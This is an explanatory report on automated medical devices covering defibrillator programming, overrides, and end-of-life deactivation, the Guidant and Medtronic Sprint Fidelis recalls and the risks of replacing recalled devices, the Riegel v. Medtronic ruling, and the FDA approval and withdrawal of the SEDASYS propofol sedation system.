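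*Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (Santobuono, 2026) found that only 15 per cent of Italian patients had the recommended high-rate programming by 2023. Use rose mainly after 2020, when manufacturers changed the default settings, and clinicians rarely reprogrammed a device later. Patients with the recommended settings received fewer shocks and less pacing. Manufacturers therefore often determine how readily a defibrillator acts, although in principle that decision is the clinician's.

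Recent rates of inappropriate therapy vary with the type of device and patient. In *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation*, a 2026 study, 8 per cent of patients followed for two years had inappropriate therapy and 16 per cent had appropriate therapy. These events did not change patients' long-term distress, which suggests that a shock does not usually leave lasting psychological damage.

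Newer designs keep the lead out of the heart and veins, which somewhat reduces signal quality. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, a registry report from 2026, reports an inappropriate shock rate of 7.1 per cent in the first year for a device with its lead under the breastbone. The rate in the earlier approval trial was 9.8 per cent, largely because the device counted atrial signals as ventricular beats. The maker had since added software to filter out the atrial signals, though better implantation technique and choice of patients may also have helped lower the rate. Devices with the lead just under the skin have first-year rates of 6.7 to 8.7 per cent.

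Children fare worse, partly because their hearts normally beat faster. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study, 22 per cent of the children had inappropriate shocks. The number dropped quickly after clinicians raised the fibrillation threshold, first to 220–230 beats a minute and later to 230–250, and lengthened the detection time. The devices still treated the life-threatening arrhythmias.

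### Magnets, programmers and remote monitoring

The quickest way to override an ICD is to hold a magnet over the generator. In most models, this suspends the detection of fast rhythms, and therefore the shocks, until the magnet is removed. Pacing for a slow heartbeat normally continues. An emergency team can use a magnet to stop a run of inappropriate shocks without knowing the patient's settings, and surgeons can use one when an electrical cutting tool might produce noise that the device would detect as fibrillation. Some models respond differently, so staff still need to check. King-Rankine and colleagues report that a magnet could switch the early 1980s model on as well as off. Temporary suspension is safer because protection returns when someone removes the magnet.

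A magnet can only stop treatment. To change it, a clinician needs a programmer, a dedicated computer that communicates with the implant wirelessly, so the security of that link is also a safety question. The clinician can use the programmer to move the rate zones, lengthen detection, adjust the discriminators, or turn off shocks while leaving pacing on. The programmer also retrieves the stored heart signals, which show why the device delivered a shock. Mitchell (2025), in *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators (ICD)*, advises a patient who has had one shock and feels well to arrange a check as soon as feasible, while several shocks, or symptoms such as fainting or chest pain, call for urgent referral.

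Remote monitoring lets clinicians review those records without a visit and correct a problem before the next shock. In a trial that Fleeman and Aleong describe, 5 per cent of remotely monitored patients had an inappropriate shock over 27 months, compared with 10.4 per cent of patients who came to the clinic every six months. The people reviewing the data achieved this reduction without taking part in any individual decision to shock. Monitoring helped most with lead faults, which often show up as noise before they cause a shock.

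### Switching off shocks at the end of life

An ICD can keep shocking a person who is dying of something else. Failing organs can provoke the arrhythmias that the device treats, and nothing in the heart's signal indicates that the patient has advanced cancer and no longer wants resuscitation. The shocks may be painful and distressing for the patient and the family, and prolong life very little. A clinician can turn them off painlessly in a few moments with a device programmer.

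The Heart Rhythm Society's 2010 consensus statement treats deactivating an implantable defibrillator as withdrawing a life-sustaining treatment, which a patient with decision-making capacity may refuse at any time, even after years of accepting it. If the patient can no longer decide, a legal surrogate may refuse it based on the patient's wishes. On this view, deactivation is neither euthanasia nor assisted suicide, because the underlying disease causes the death. A clinician who objects on grounds of conscience may decline to deactivate the device but should help the patient find a colleague who will.

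Some ethicists argue that an implant which has worked inside someone for years has become more like a transplanted organ than a ventilator, and that switching it off is closer to an act against the patient's body than to stopping a treatment. The argument is strongest for pacemakers, since a patient who depends on one completely may die within minutes of its being turned off. It is weaker for an ICD's shocks, because turning them off has no immediate effect on the heart and leads to death only if an arrhythmia occurs. A right to refuse resuscitation would also be worth little if patients lost it once the device was implanted.

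Someone has to raise the question of deactivating a defibrillator while there is still time to discuss it. In MADIT-II, clinicians deactivated 12 patients' devices, usually because of terminal illness, while 105 people in the ICD group died. Many of those deaths were probably too sudden for a discussion, so the figures do not show how many conversations doctors missed. If a patient is dying at home, a nurse may need to tape a magnet over the device to prevent shocks until someone can bring the programmer used to deactivate it.

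## Defibrillator defects and the cost of withdrawing a device

An implantable defibrillator can identify a lethal rhythm and still fail to stop it, because the shock has to travel through wiring and a lead to reach the heart. Defects in that path led to two large American recalls, of Guidant's generators in 2005 and Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads in 2007. A manufacturer can withdraw unsold devices quickly, but removing one from a patient requires surgery, which can do more harm than the defect.

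### What Guidant knew about its short circuits

In three Guidant defibrillator models, the insulation around a high-voltage wire could deteriorate. During a shock, current could then escape into the titanium case instead of reaching the heart. If enough current entered the internal circuits, the device stopped working, and the patient lost both shocks and pacing. In a July notice to clinicians, the FDA (2005) warned that the device gave no sign of impending failure and that no test could predict one.

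Prosecutors later alleged that Guidant had known since 2002 that one of these models, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, was prone to short-circuiting. The company changed how it made the device that April and again in November. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006), which Guidant commissioned, found that doctors still went on to implant about 4,000 uncorrected units. Guidant shipped about 1,300 of those from its own stock, and its sales staff and hospitals already held the rest. The company did not try to retrieve them.

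According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, Guidant told the FDA in August 2003 that the design changes did not affect safety or effectiveness. In early 2004, Guidant allegedly found a similar fault in two more models, the Contak Renewal and Renewal 2. A patient in Spain whose Renewal had short-circuited died that July. The company then sent doctors an overnight letter that it called a "Product Update". Prosecutors said the letter was a safety correction that the law required Guidant to report to the FDA within ten days.

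Guidant eventually stopped shipping the faulty Renewal defibrillators because of the danger, but let doctors implant hundreds that had already shipped. It advised its sales representatives to tell doctors that "nothing was broken", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

The FDA had some of this information too, because Guidant had sent it a long annual report in February 2005 showing that some devices were short-circuiting. The FDA treated such reports as confidential and did not publish the data (Meier 2005, *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices*).

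### A death, two doctors and a prosecution

Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died on 14 March 2005 while mountain biking, when his Prizm 2 defibrillator short-circuited. Guidant had received a report of another failure ten days earlier, according to The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (2005).

Two of Oukrop's doctors in Minneapolis, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, took up the case. HealthDay reported that the team searched the FDA's adverse-event database and found similar short circuits. The team had 47 other patients with the same model. *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) describes how Oukrop's physicians urged Guidant to warn other doctors, but company officials declined because they did not consider the problem significant. Guidant did not write to doctors until 25 May, the day *The New York Times* ran a story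 on the device. On 17 June, at the FDA's urging, Guidant recalled about 29,000 devices of the three models. By December the FDA had received reports of 32 Prizm 2 failures, including two deaths, and 35 Renewal failures, including five deaths.

Guidant argued in its defence that replacing an implanted device was riskier than leaving it in. For most patients that was probably true, as the calculation below shows. But this does not explain why the company let doctors implant old stock when a corrected version existed, since a patient without a device could receive the corrected one with no extra surgery. It also does not justify not telling patients who already had the device about the defect, since they might have weighed the risks differently.

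Under its internal rules, Guidant was likely to stay silent about a rare fault. Myerburg and colleagues found that engineers usually began formally tracking a fault only after four similar events in 12 months, and that doctors had little part in the process. Guidant told doctors about a fault when a device performed worse than predicted, so a rare fault could kill people without prompting a warning if the device's overall reliability stayed within the prediction. The panel recommended that the risk of a preventable death always take priority over such statistics.

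The panel also stated that Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA as required. It had relied on Guidant's documents without verifying that they were complete, and the company's guilty plea later contradicted the panel's statement. In April 2010 Guidant admitted submitting a false and misleading report about the Prizm 2 and failing to notify the FDA of the Renewal correction, both misdemeanours, according to MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010). Judge Donovan Frank rejected the first plea agreement. In 2011 he imposed a fine of about $254 million, forfeiture of $42 million and three years' probation with unannounced inspections of the company's records. The fine and forfeiture together were about 8 per cent of Guidant's 2004 sales.

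### Remedies that caused trouble of their own

Some of Guidant's other recalls in 2005 required only reprogramming, but even reprogramming could make a device fail. A memory error could lock any of about 21,000 defibrillators into one function. Guidant advised clinicians to prevent this by setting the storage of certain heart recordings to zero. In devices that already held such recordings, the new setting could itself trigger the lock-up. By January 2006 Guidant had confirmed 33 failures, none of them fatal, and 30 of them came from following its advice.

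Another recall involved a family of about 46,000 devices in which the internal switch that responds to a magnet could stick closed, which could leave the device unable to treat a fast rhythm. Guidant suggested that doctors consider programming the switch off. The device could then still treat a fast rhythm, but the magnet override, the quickest way to stop treatment, no longer worked.

### Sprint Fidelis: a fracture that could cause a shock or prevent one

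Medtronic suspended sales of its Sprint Fidelis lead on 15 October 2007. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them, including 172,000 in the United States, according to the FDA. The fine conductors inside the lead could fracture, and the consequences depended on which one broke.

Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), a letter to doctors, reported that about 90 per cent of the confirmed fractures were in the conductors that sense the heartbeat and pace the heart. A break there can cause a loss of pacing, or create electrical noise that leads to inappropriate shocks, sometimes several in a row. The other 10 per cent were in the high-voltage conductor, where a break could stop a necessary shock from reaching the heart. Medtronic identified five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor.

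Doctors at Hauser's centre were again among those who spotted the problem. *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead* describes how they noticed more failures than they expected, compared 583 Fidelis leads with an older Medtronic lead, the Sprint Quattro, and searched the FDA's database for further cases.

Medtronic's estimates of the lead's reliability depended heavily on how it counted failures. Its analysis of returned leads suggested that 99.2 per cent were still working after 30 months. Remote monitoring of about 25,000 leads gave 97.7 per cent, nearly three times as many failures. Medtronic acknowledged that the returned leads gave too favourable a picture, because doctors do not send back every lead that fails. The older lead's figure was 99.1 per cent. The difference between the monitoring figure and the older lead's was not yet statistically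 significant, but Medtronic expected it to become so and stopped selling the newer lead. Later data supported that decision. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* (Bracke and van Gelder, 2015) cites five-year failure rates of 9.1 per cent in Medtronic's monitoring data and 16.8 per cent in a Canadian group.

Unlike Guidant's short circuit, a lead fracture often gives some warning, because it tends to raise the lead's electrical resistance. Medtronic therefore advised doctors to switch on alerts for abnormal readings and to make the defibrillator count more fast beats before treating. Newer software that checks for signs of a failing lead could not repair the fracture, but it further reduced inappropriate shocks. In one study that Bracke and van Gelder describe, these fell from 69 to 17 per cent, and the average cluster shrank from 13 shocks to 3.

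### When leaving a recalled device in place is safer

In autumn 2005 the Canadian cardiologist Andrew Krahn saw three patients within a month who had developed serious infections after doctors replaced their recalled defibrillators. One of them died, he told Elrod (2006) in *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement*. The cases prompted the survey in *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (Gould and Krahn, 2006), which covered 17 Canadian centres with 2,915 patients who had recalled devices. Doctors had replaced the devices in 533 of these patients. Over an average follow-up of under three months, 43 of the 533 (8.1 per cent) had complications, 31 (5.8 per cent) needed another operation, and two died after surgeons removed infected hardware. The centres reported only three malfunctions from the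 recalled faults, none of which harmed a patient.

These figures allow a rough comparison of the two choices. Suppose a patient's device has five years left before its battery would need replacing anyway. Considering deaths alone, leaving the device in is safer when

f × k × 5 < m

where f is the yearly chance that the device fails when needed, k is the share of those failures that kill the patient, and m is the chance of dying because of the replacement. In the Canadian survey, m was 2 in 533, or 0.38 per cent.

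In December 2005 Guidant projected that 0.10 to 0.24 per cent of the remaining Prizm 2 devices and 0.72 to 1.83 per cent of the remaining Renewals would fail. The table treats these as totals for the rest of the devices' lives, spreads them over five years and assumes that every failure occurs when the patient needs treatment. Five of the 35 known Renewal failures were associated with a death, so one value for k is one in seven. The last column shows the worst case, in which every failure is fatal.

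| Device | Yearly chance of failure | Five-year chance of death if one failure in seven is fatal | If every failure is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizm 2 | 0.02–0.05% | 0.01–0.03% | 0.10–0.24% |
| Renewal | 0.14–0.37% | 0.10–0.26% | 0.72–1.83% |

For the Prizm 2, leaving the device in is safer even on the worst assumption. For the Renewal, leaving it in is safer if one failure in seven is fatal, but not if all are. At the top of Guidant's range, replacement is safer once more than about one failure in five is fatal. The 5.8 per cent chance of another operation is a further reason to leave a device in.

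The risk estimates are uncertain. With only two deaths among 533 patients, the true risk of dying from replacement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.3 per cent. Some failures also go unrecorded, because nobody examines the device of a patient who dies suddenly. Guidant's upper projection for the Renewal tripled between June and September 2005, so patients who decided early relied on a figure that was far too low. Surgical risk also varies. HealthDay (2006) reported that only 1.24 per cent of 732 replacements studied by Mayo Clinic researchers led to complications requiring another procedure. Most of those replacements were not responses to recalls.

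More elaborate models also favoured leaving most devices in place. Gula, Massel and colleagues simulated both choices with the Canadian data in *Survival rates as a guide to implanted cardioverter-defibrillator replacement strategies* (2007). They estimated five-year survival at 60.38 per cent with replacement and 60.66 per cent without, a difference that was not significant. Replacement improved survival at seven years only if at least 1.8 per cent of devices failed each year. That threshold is higher than the rough calculation implies, partly because many of these patients die of other causes and a defective device does no harm to someone who never needs a shock.

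*Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, another decision analysis, put the threshold for replacing a device at a failure rate of about 3 per cent for most patients with defibrillators and around 1 per cent for those at very high risk of fatal arrhythmias. For people who depend on a pacemaker, the threshold was only 0.3 per cent, because they need the device all the time.

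The calculation for Fidelis leads is similar. Bracke and van Gelder assume that 3 per cent of leads fail each year and that 2 to 3 per cent of patients would die each year without a working defibrillator. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of death below 0.1 per cent. In one Canadian series, 8.1 per cent of patients had major complications when doctors extracted a Fidelis lead. Bracke and van Gelder therefore favour waiting until the generator needs replacing, then adding a new lead and leaving the old one in the body.

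Doctors did not always reason this way. In a 2006 European survey that Patient Care Online described, some doctors replaced none of their patients' recalled devices and others replaced all. Patients differ in how often they need shocks and how well they tolerate surgery, so some variation is reasonable, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole range.

### Surveillance and disclosure since 2005

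After the scandal, Guidant began publishing the number of malfunctions in each model alongside the number of devices in use. The Heart Rhythm Society issued recommendations in 2006 on how companies should announce defects. Medtronic followed them in the Fidelis case, attaching the society's standard notice to its letter to doctors and planning to write to patients a week later. Remote monitoring also let manufacturers find failures without waiting for someone to return a broken part.

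The reporting system is still slow and incomplete. A 2025 study in *The BMJ* examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6 per cent were late, and many others had missing or invalid dates. A few manufacturers submitted most of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) reports that researchers argued in a linked editorial for active surveillance using data from routine care. The system has also relied on unusually persistent doctors. Journal Watch's *What Are the Lessons of the Riata ICD Lead Recall?* (2012) credits Hauser with a watchdog role in the Guidant and Fidelis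 cases, and he later wrote about the recall of St. Jude's Riata leads.

In July 2025 Boston Scientific, which had bought Guidant, warned doctors that calcium could build up on the coils of some Endotak Reliance leads and insulate them, which could keep the heart from receiving the full shock. The FDA published an early alert within weeks, under a pilot programme for faster recall communication (described in 24x7), but by the date of the company's letter Boston Scientific had already reported 386 serious injuries and 16 deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA. Fierce Biotech's *FDA updates serious recall alert for Boston Scientific implanted defibrillator leads* reported that the agency later advised replacing leads with a resistance above 150 ohms. Because this fault shows up in routine measurements, doctors can operate only on the patients at greatest risk.

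### Riegel v. Medtronic and the right to sue

Lawsuits are another way to discover defects and compensate patients, but the US Supreme Court restricted them in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel suffered a heart block in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, and the label advised against using it in an artery like his. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, alleging that Medtronic had designed, made and labelled the catheter badly.

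The court applied a 1976 federal law that bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. It held, by eight votes to one, that premarket approval creates federal requirements for the particular device, because the manufacturer must sell it essentially as the FDA approved it. The court reasoned that state liability law also imposes requirements, since a jury that found the catheter's approved design unsafe would in effect be demanding a different one. The federal law therefore barred the Riegels' suit.

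The ruling does not cover every device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker lead that reached the market through the 510(k) route, because a finding of substantial equivalence generally does not set safety requirements for the device. Even after premarket approval, patients can sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. But they cannot sue simply because the company deceived the FDA, since the Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that only the federal government can pursue that kind of claim. This limit matters in a case like Guidant's, where much of the wrongdoing was misleading the regulator.

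Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its harms for all patients, while a jury sees only the patient the device injured. A defibrillator that saves thousands of people and fails a few could look indefensible in a trial about one failure. Different juries could also demand incompatible designs.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women, and that it had given no sign of wanting to remove their existing right to compensation. The recalls partly support her, because the FDA judges a device on what is known at approval, and Guidant's short circuits and Medtronic's fractures became apparent only after doctors had implanted thousands of devices. Scalia's argument is stronger for risks that the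 agency has weighed.

Federal courts applied *Riegel* to the Fidelis lead even though the FDA had approved it as a supplement to an earlier approval, a route that often involves no new clinical trial. They dismissed the patients' consolidated claims, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in October 2010. Medtronic agreed that month to pay $268 million to settle the Fidelis lawsuits, without admitting liability. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2008 and 2009 to reverse *Riegel*, but neither became law.

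## SEDASYS and the automation of sedation

SEDASYS was a machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, procedures in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel or down the throat to the stomach. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, designed it so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could use propofol without an anaesthetist giving the drug. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010 and approved it in 2013, and Ethicon withdrew it in 2016.

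An implantable defibrillator acts alone because waiting could kill the patient, but with a sedative the greater danger is giving too much. Propofol works quickly, and patients wake from it clear-headed. However, a slightly larger dose can take them from moderate sedation, in which they still respond to a voice or a touch, to general anaesthesia, in which they respond to nothing and may stop breathing. The drug's American label therefore limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Gastroenterology teams without such a person usually gave midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid such as fentanyl.

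*The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, puts the cost of bringing in an anaesthetist at $600 to $2,000 a case and the cost of SEDASYS at $150 to $200. Ethicon's commercial argument for the device rested largely on that difference.

### A controller that could only reduce the drug

SEDASYS monitored oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and responsiveness, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013). To test responsiveness, the machine made a sound and vibrated a handset, and the patient pressed a button in reply. A patient who stopped replying might be slipping into deeper sedation. If a patient was deaf or had severe arthritis, a clinician could check the patient and answer instead.

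The clinician began by entering a maintenance rate, the steady flow of propofol that they expected to keep the patient comfortable. From this rate and the patient's weight, the machine calculated a loading dose, delivered it over three minutes and then switched to the maintenance rate. The clinician could later raise the rate, or press a button for a single extra dose if the patient was briefly in discomfort. Several limits applied:

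- the initial maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min);
- the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases, and the size of an increase depended on how well the patient was responding to the handset;
- the clinician had to wait 90 seconds between extra doses;
- the machine gave no propofol unless oxygen was available.

The waiting times kept clinicians from ordering a second increase before the first had taken effect.

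For a 70-kilogram patient, the highest initial rate of 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute is 5.25 milligrams a minute. An extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram is 17.5 milligrams, which the pump delivers in about 14 seconds. One press of the button therefore gives as much drug as three minutes and 20 seconds of infusion at that rate.

Once the drug was flowing, the machine's response depended on the problem it detected.

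| Situation | Machine's action on propofol | Left to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow alarm: oxygen saturation down to 92 per cent, or breathing slowing | Pauses it, then resumes at a lower rate when the alarm clears | Assessing the patient |
| Red alarm: breathing has stopped (apnoea) or oxygen is very low | Stops it | Restarting it by hand |
| Red alarm: abnormal heart rate or blood pressure, fast breathing or high carbon dioxide | None | Deciding whether to stop it |
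| No alarm, but the patient is uncomfortable | None | Raising the rate or giving an extra dose |

Ethicon chose not to have the system change the sedative dose in the third situation, because those signs do not correlate closely with over-sedation. Low blood pressure, for example, may come from a vasovagal reaction, the reflex behind ordinary fainting. Reducing the sedative may then be the wrong response, so a doctor has to work out the cause.

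SEDASYS was a closed-loop device in only one direction. It could cut the dose automatically, but only a person could raise it above the current rate. Talmage Egan, an anaesthesiologist, describes the design in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* as a pump and a set of monitors linked by an alarm system that can "interrupt or constrain drug delivery". Egan had been a paid adviser to Ethicon and held a small stake in Scott Labs, which FDA records list as the applicant for the device.

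This asymmetry makes sense for propofol. A patient who gets too little is uncomfortable and can usually show it, while a patient who gets too much may be unable to breathe or complain. The drug also wears off quickly, so stopping it is a reasonable fallback. With oxygen, SEDASYS worked in the opposite direction, automatically increasing the supply. It normally gave 2 litres a minute, rising to 8 if saturation fell below 96 per cent and to 12 at 88 per cent or less. For both treatments, the designers let the machine act alone in the direction that was less likely to hurt the patient.

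The limits on the clinician were looser. During any alarm, a clinician could still give an extra dose of propofol, and only the 90-second wait could block it. If apnoea or low oxygen had triggered the alarm, the machine also displayed a warning. An override that lets a person stop a machine adds protection, but this one also let a person keep sedating a patient after the machine had stopped. In the main trial, teams gave at least one extra dose in 77 per cent of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27 per cent of all the propofol that colonoscopy patients received.

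### The pivotal trial

Ethicon first tested SEDASYS on 96 patients in the United States and Belgium, with an anaesthesiologist in the room throughout. It then ran a trial without one, in which investigators at eight American centres randomly assigned 1,000 adults between March and October 2007 to SEDASYS (496) or to their centre's usual sedation with midazolam and an opioid (504). In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

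The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long oxygen saturation fell below 90 per cent, so a lower score is better. A patient who spent a minute at 85 per cent would score roughly 5 × 60, or 300.

| Result | Colonoscopy: SEDASYS | Colonoscopy: usual drugs | Upper endoscopy: SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy: usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Average oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
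| Had an episode of low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in oxygen scores was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two centres had much worse scores than the others in both groups, but the colonoscopy result held when the FDA's reviewers excluded them. Doctors were considerably more satisfied with SEDASYS. No SEDASYS patient died or went to hospital.

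Patients on SEDASYS stopped breathing about as often as patients in the comparison group, but their oxygen saturation fell less. One likely reason is the automatic oxygen supply. The investigators tried to control for oxygen by giving everyone in the comparison group at least 2 litres a minute, but SEDASYS could raise the flow to 8 litres a minute as soon as saturation fell, and extra oxygen keeps saturation up for a while in someone who is not breathing. If so, patients benefited more from the automation of oxygen than from the automation of the sedative.

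The trial's most contested finding concerned how deeply patients were sedated. Twelve SEDASYS patients (2.4 per cent) had at least one episode of deeper sedation than intended, compared with five (1.0 per cent) on the usual drugs. Five SEDASYS patients and one in the comparison group briefly reached general anaesthesia. With so few cases, both differences could have been chance. Ethicon argued that none of the five SEDASYS patients who reached general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or lost oxygen, and that the machine's safeguards were there to prevent that progression. Officials at the FDA's device centre called the episodes a "serious safety signal", because the people in the room had no training in managing an anaesthetised patient. If the SEDASYS rate of one in a hundred were accurate, a million procedures would lead to about 10,000 episodes of unplanned general anaesthesia.

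The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about the dispute, shows that the two sides also disagreed about what the machine should be compared with. Ethicon had compared it with the drugs it expected to replace. The device centre wanted a comparison with propofol given without the machine by someone trained in general anaesthesia, as the drug's label required. Ethicon's trial was a fair test for a clinic that had been using midazolam. But the company was also offering the machine as a cheaper alternative to anaesthetists, and the trial could not show whether patients would be as safe with it as with an anaesthetist.

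Other criticisms were more routine. NEJM Clinician noted that the trial was industry-funded and open-label, so staff knew which treatment each patient was receiving. That knowledge matters more for satisfaction scores than for oximeter readings. The FDA's outside advisers also worried that the trial had few centres, that their usual sedation varied, and that low oxygen was a stand-in for the injuries patients care about.

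### Rejection, appeal and approval

Ethicon applied for premarket approval in March 2008. On 28 May 2009 the FDA's advisory panel on anaesthesiology devices voted 8–2 in favour, with conditions. The panel voted unanimously that one person should do nothing except watch the machine and the patient's airway. It also asked for training in airway management, a study after approval and a gradual launch. It voted 6–4 for an age limit of 70, which the FDA and Ethicon later replaced with a limit based on patients' general health.

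The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the machine at the panel meeting. According to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review, its objections included a lack of safety data, limits on how well the machine measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and the machine's inability to prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. The last objection was the strongest, because SEDASYS could stop the drug but could not tilt the patient's head back, open the airway or squeeze air into the lungs through a mask. Anaesthesiologists stood to lose work to the machine, but the trial's episodes of deep sedation gave their warning some support.

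In February 2010 the FDA's device centre overruled its advisers and told Ethicon in a letter that the machine was not approvable. Besides the deep sedation, it objected that nobody had tested the proposed training in a study of patient outcomes. Ethicon replied that the trial itself had validated the training, because its investigators had received it beforehand. This was a reasonable point about the investigators, but the trial could not show how staff at ordinary clinics would manage. Tsikitas reported in *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* that the company's spokeswoman said the letter did not mean the FDA had found the machine unsafe, and that it offered routes to approval such as further studies. The European Union and Canada both approved SEDASYS that year.

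Ethicon appealed to the FDA commissioner. It was only the second company in 20 years to do so, and the first had lost, according to FDAnews' *Hamburg Agrees to Hear Appeal of Rejection of Ethicon Device*. The commissioner's office arranged for a new panel of nine experts to hear both sides in December 2011, but the panel never met. The FDA agreed to review the application again, and Ethicon dropped the appeal, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*.

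The FDA approved SEDASYS on 3 May 2013 on the basis of the same 2007 trial. The main changes concerned the people around the machine:

- **Patients.** Doctors could use it only for minimal to moderate sedation, during colonoscopy or upper endoscopy, in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease.
- **Staff.** The person managing sedation could take no part in the procedure and needed specific training. An independent society of anaesthetic pharmacologists developed a course with online teaching and five simulated emergencies.
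- **Setting.** An anaesthesia professional had to be "immediately available", which the FDA defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency. Ethicon had to write this into its contracts with hospitals and clinics.

The FDA let SEDASYS do part of an anaesthetist's job on condition that an anaesthetist stayed in the building. The agency intended this restriction to be provisional and required two post-approval studies to show whether it could be lifted.

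One study would directly test whether clinicians paid attention to the machine. Observers would follow 866 patients and record whether the team assessed the patient at every yellow alarm for low oxygen and treated the patient appropriately at every red one. The FDA expected a response rate of 100 per cent, and a single confirmed failure to respond could keep the restriction in place.

The other study would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to step in and rescue one. Its purpose was to show that this happened in no more than one patient per 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one per 1,000, a study of this size would see 7.43 rescues on average, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be

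e^(−7.43) × (1 + 7.43) ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. A study with one rescue or none would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. Two rescues, or a single one that resulted from poor training, would keep the restriction. The 2007 trial was much too small to settle the matter. Even if none of its 496 SEDASYS patients had needed rescuing, the true rate could have been as high as six per 1,000.

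Because neither study finished, the restriction applied for as long as Ethicon sold the machine. The FDA lists both studies as terminated. The alarm study ended with 51 patients, according to Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

### Why Ethicon withdrew it

When SEDASYS was approved, Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for these procedures. Only four hospitals took part in the initial launch. In March 2016 Ethicon announced that it was leaving the business to focus on products with better growth prospects. A month earlier its parent, Johnson & Johnson, had announced about 3,000 job cuts in medical devices, as Gapinski reported in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

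Ethicon denied that safety had played a part in the decision. It had issued a Class I recall in 2015, but the problem was unrelated to dosing. Some users had cleaned the control unit by methods not in the instructions, and the plastic had degraded, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a copy of FDA data kept by a consortium of journalists. The head of gastroenterology at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, which used SEDASYS in more than 8,000 procedures, said Ethicon had told the hospital that the decision was "driven purely by economics".

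SEDASYS cost much less than an anaesthetist but was still hard to sell, which AORN attributes to how American insurers paid for colonoscopies. They typically paid the gastroenterologist and the facility a single bundled sum that included sedation equipment and drugs, while an anaesthetist who came in to give propofol billed the insurer separately. SEDASYS therefore saved the insurer money, but the facility had to pay for the disposable parts, and up to $200,000 for the machine, out of the bundled sum. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient. After finding that it added to the cost and set-up time of each case, the hospital reserved it for people who were hard to sedate with the usual drugs.

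The conditions of approval made the economics worse. Clinics had to keep an anaesthesia professional on site, so they could not save the whole cost of one, and many colonoscopy patients were too ill to qualify. An anaesthesia manager in South Carolina suspected that facilities also feared lawsuits, and said that some wanted to use the machine in place of an anaesthetist, which the label did not allow. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who had chaired the anaesthesiologists' committee on SEDASYS, complained that the staffing rule was unclear about whether the anaesthesia professional had to be in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the institution.

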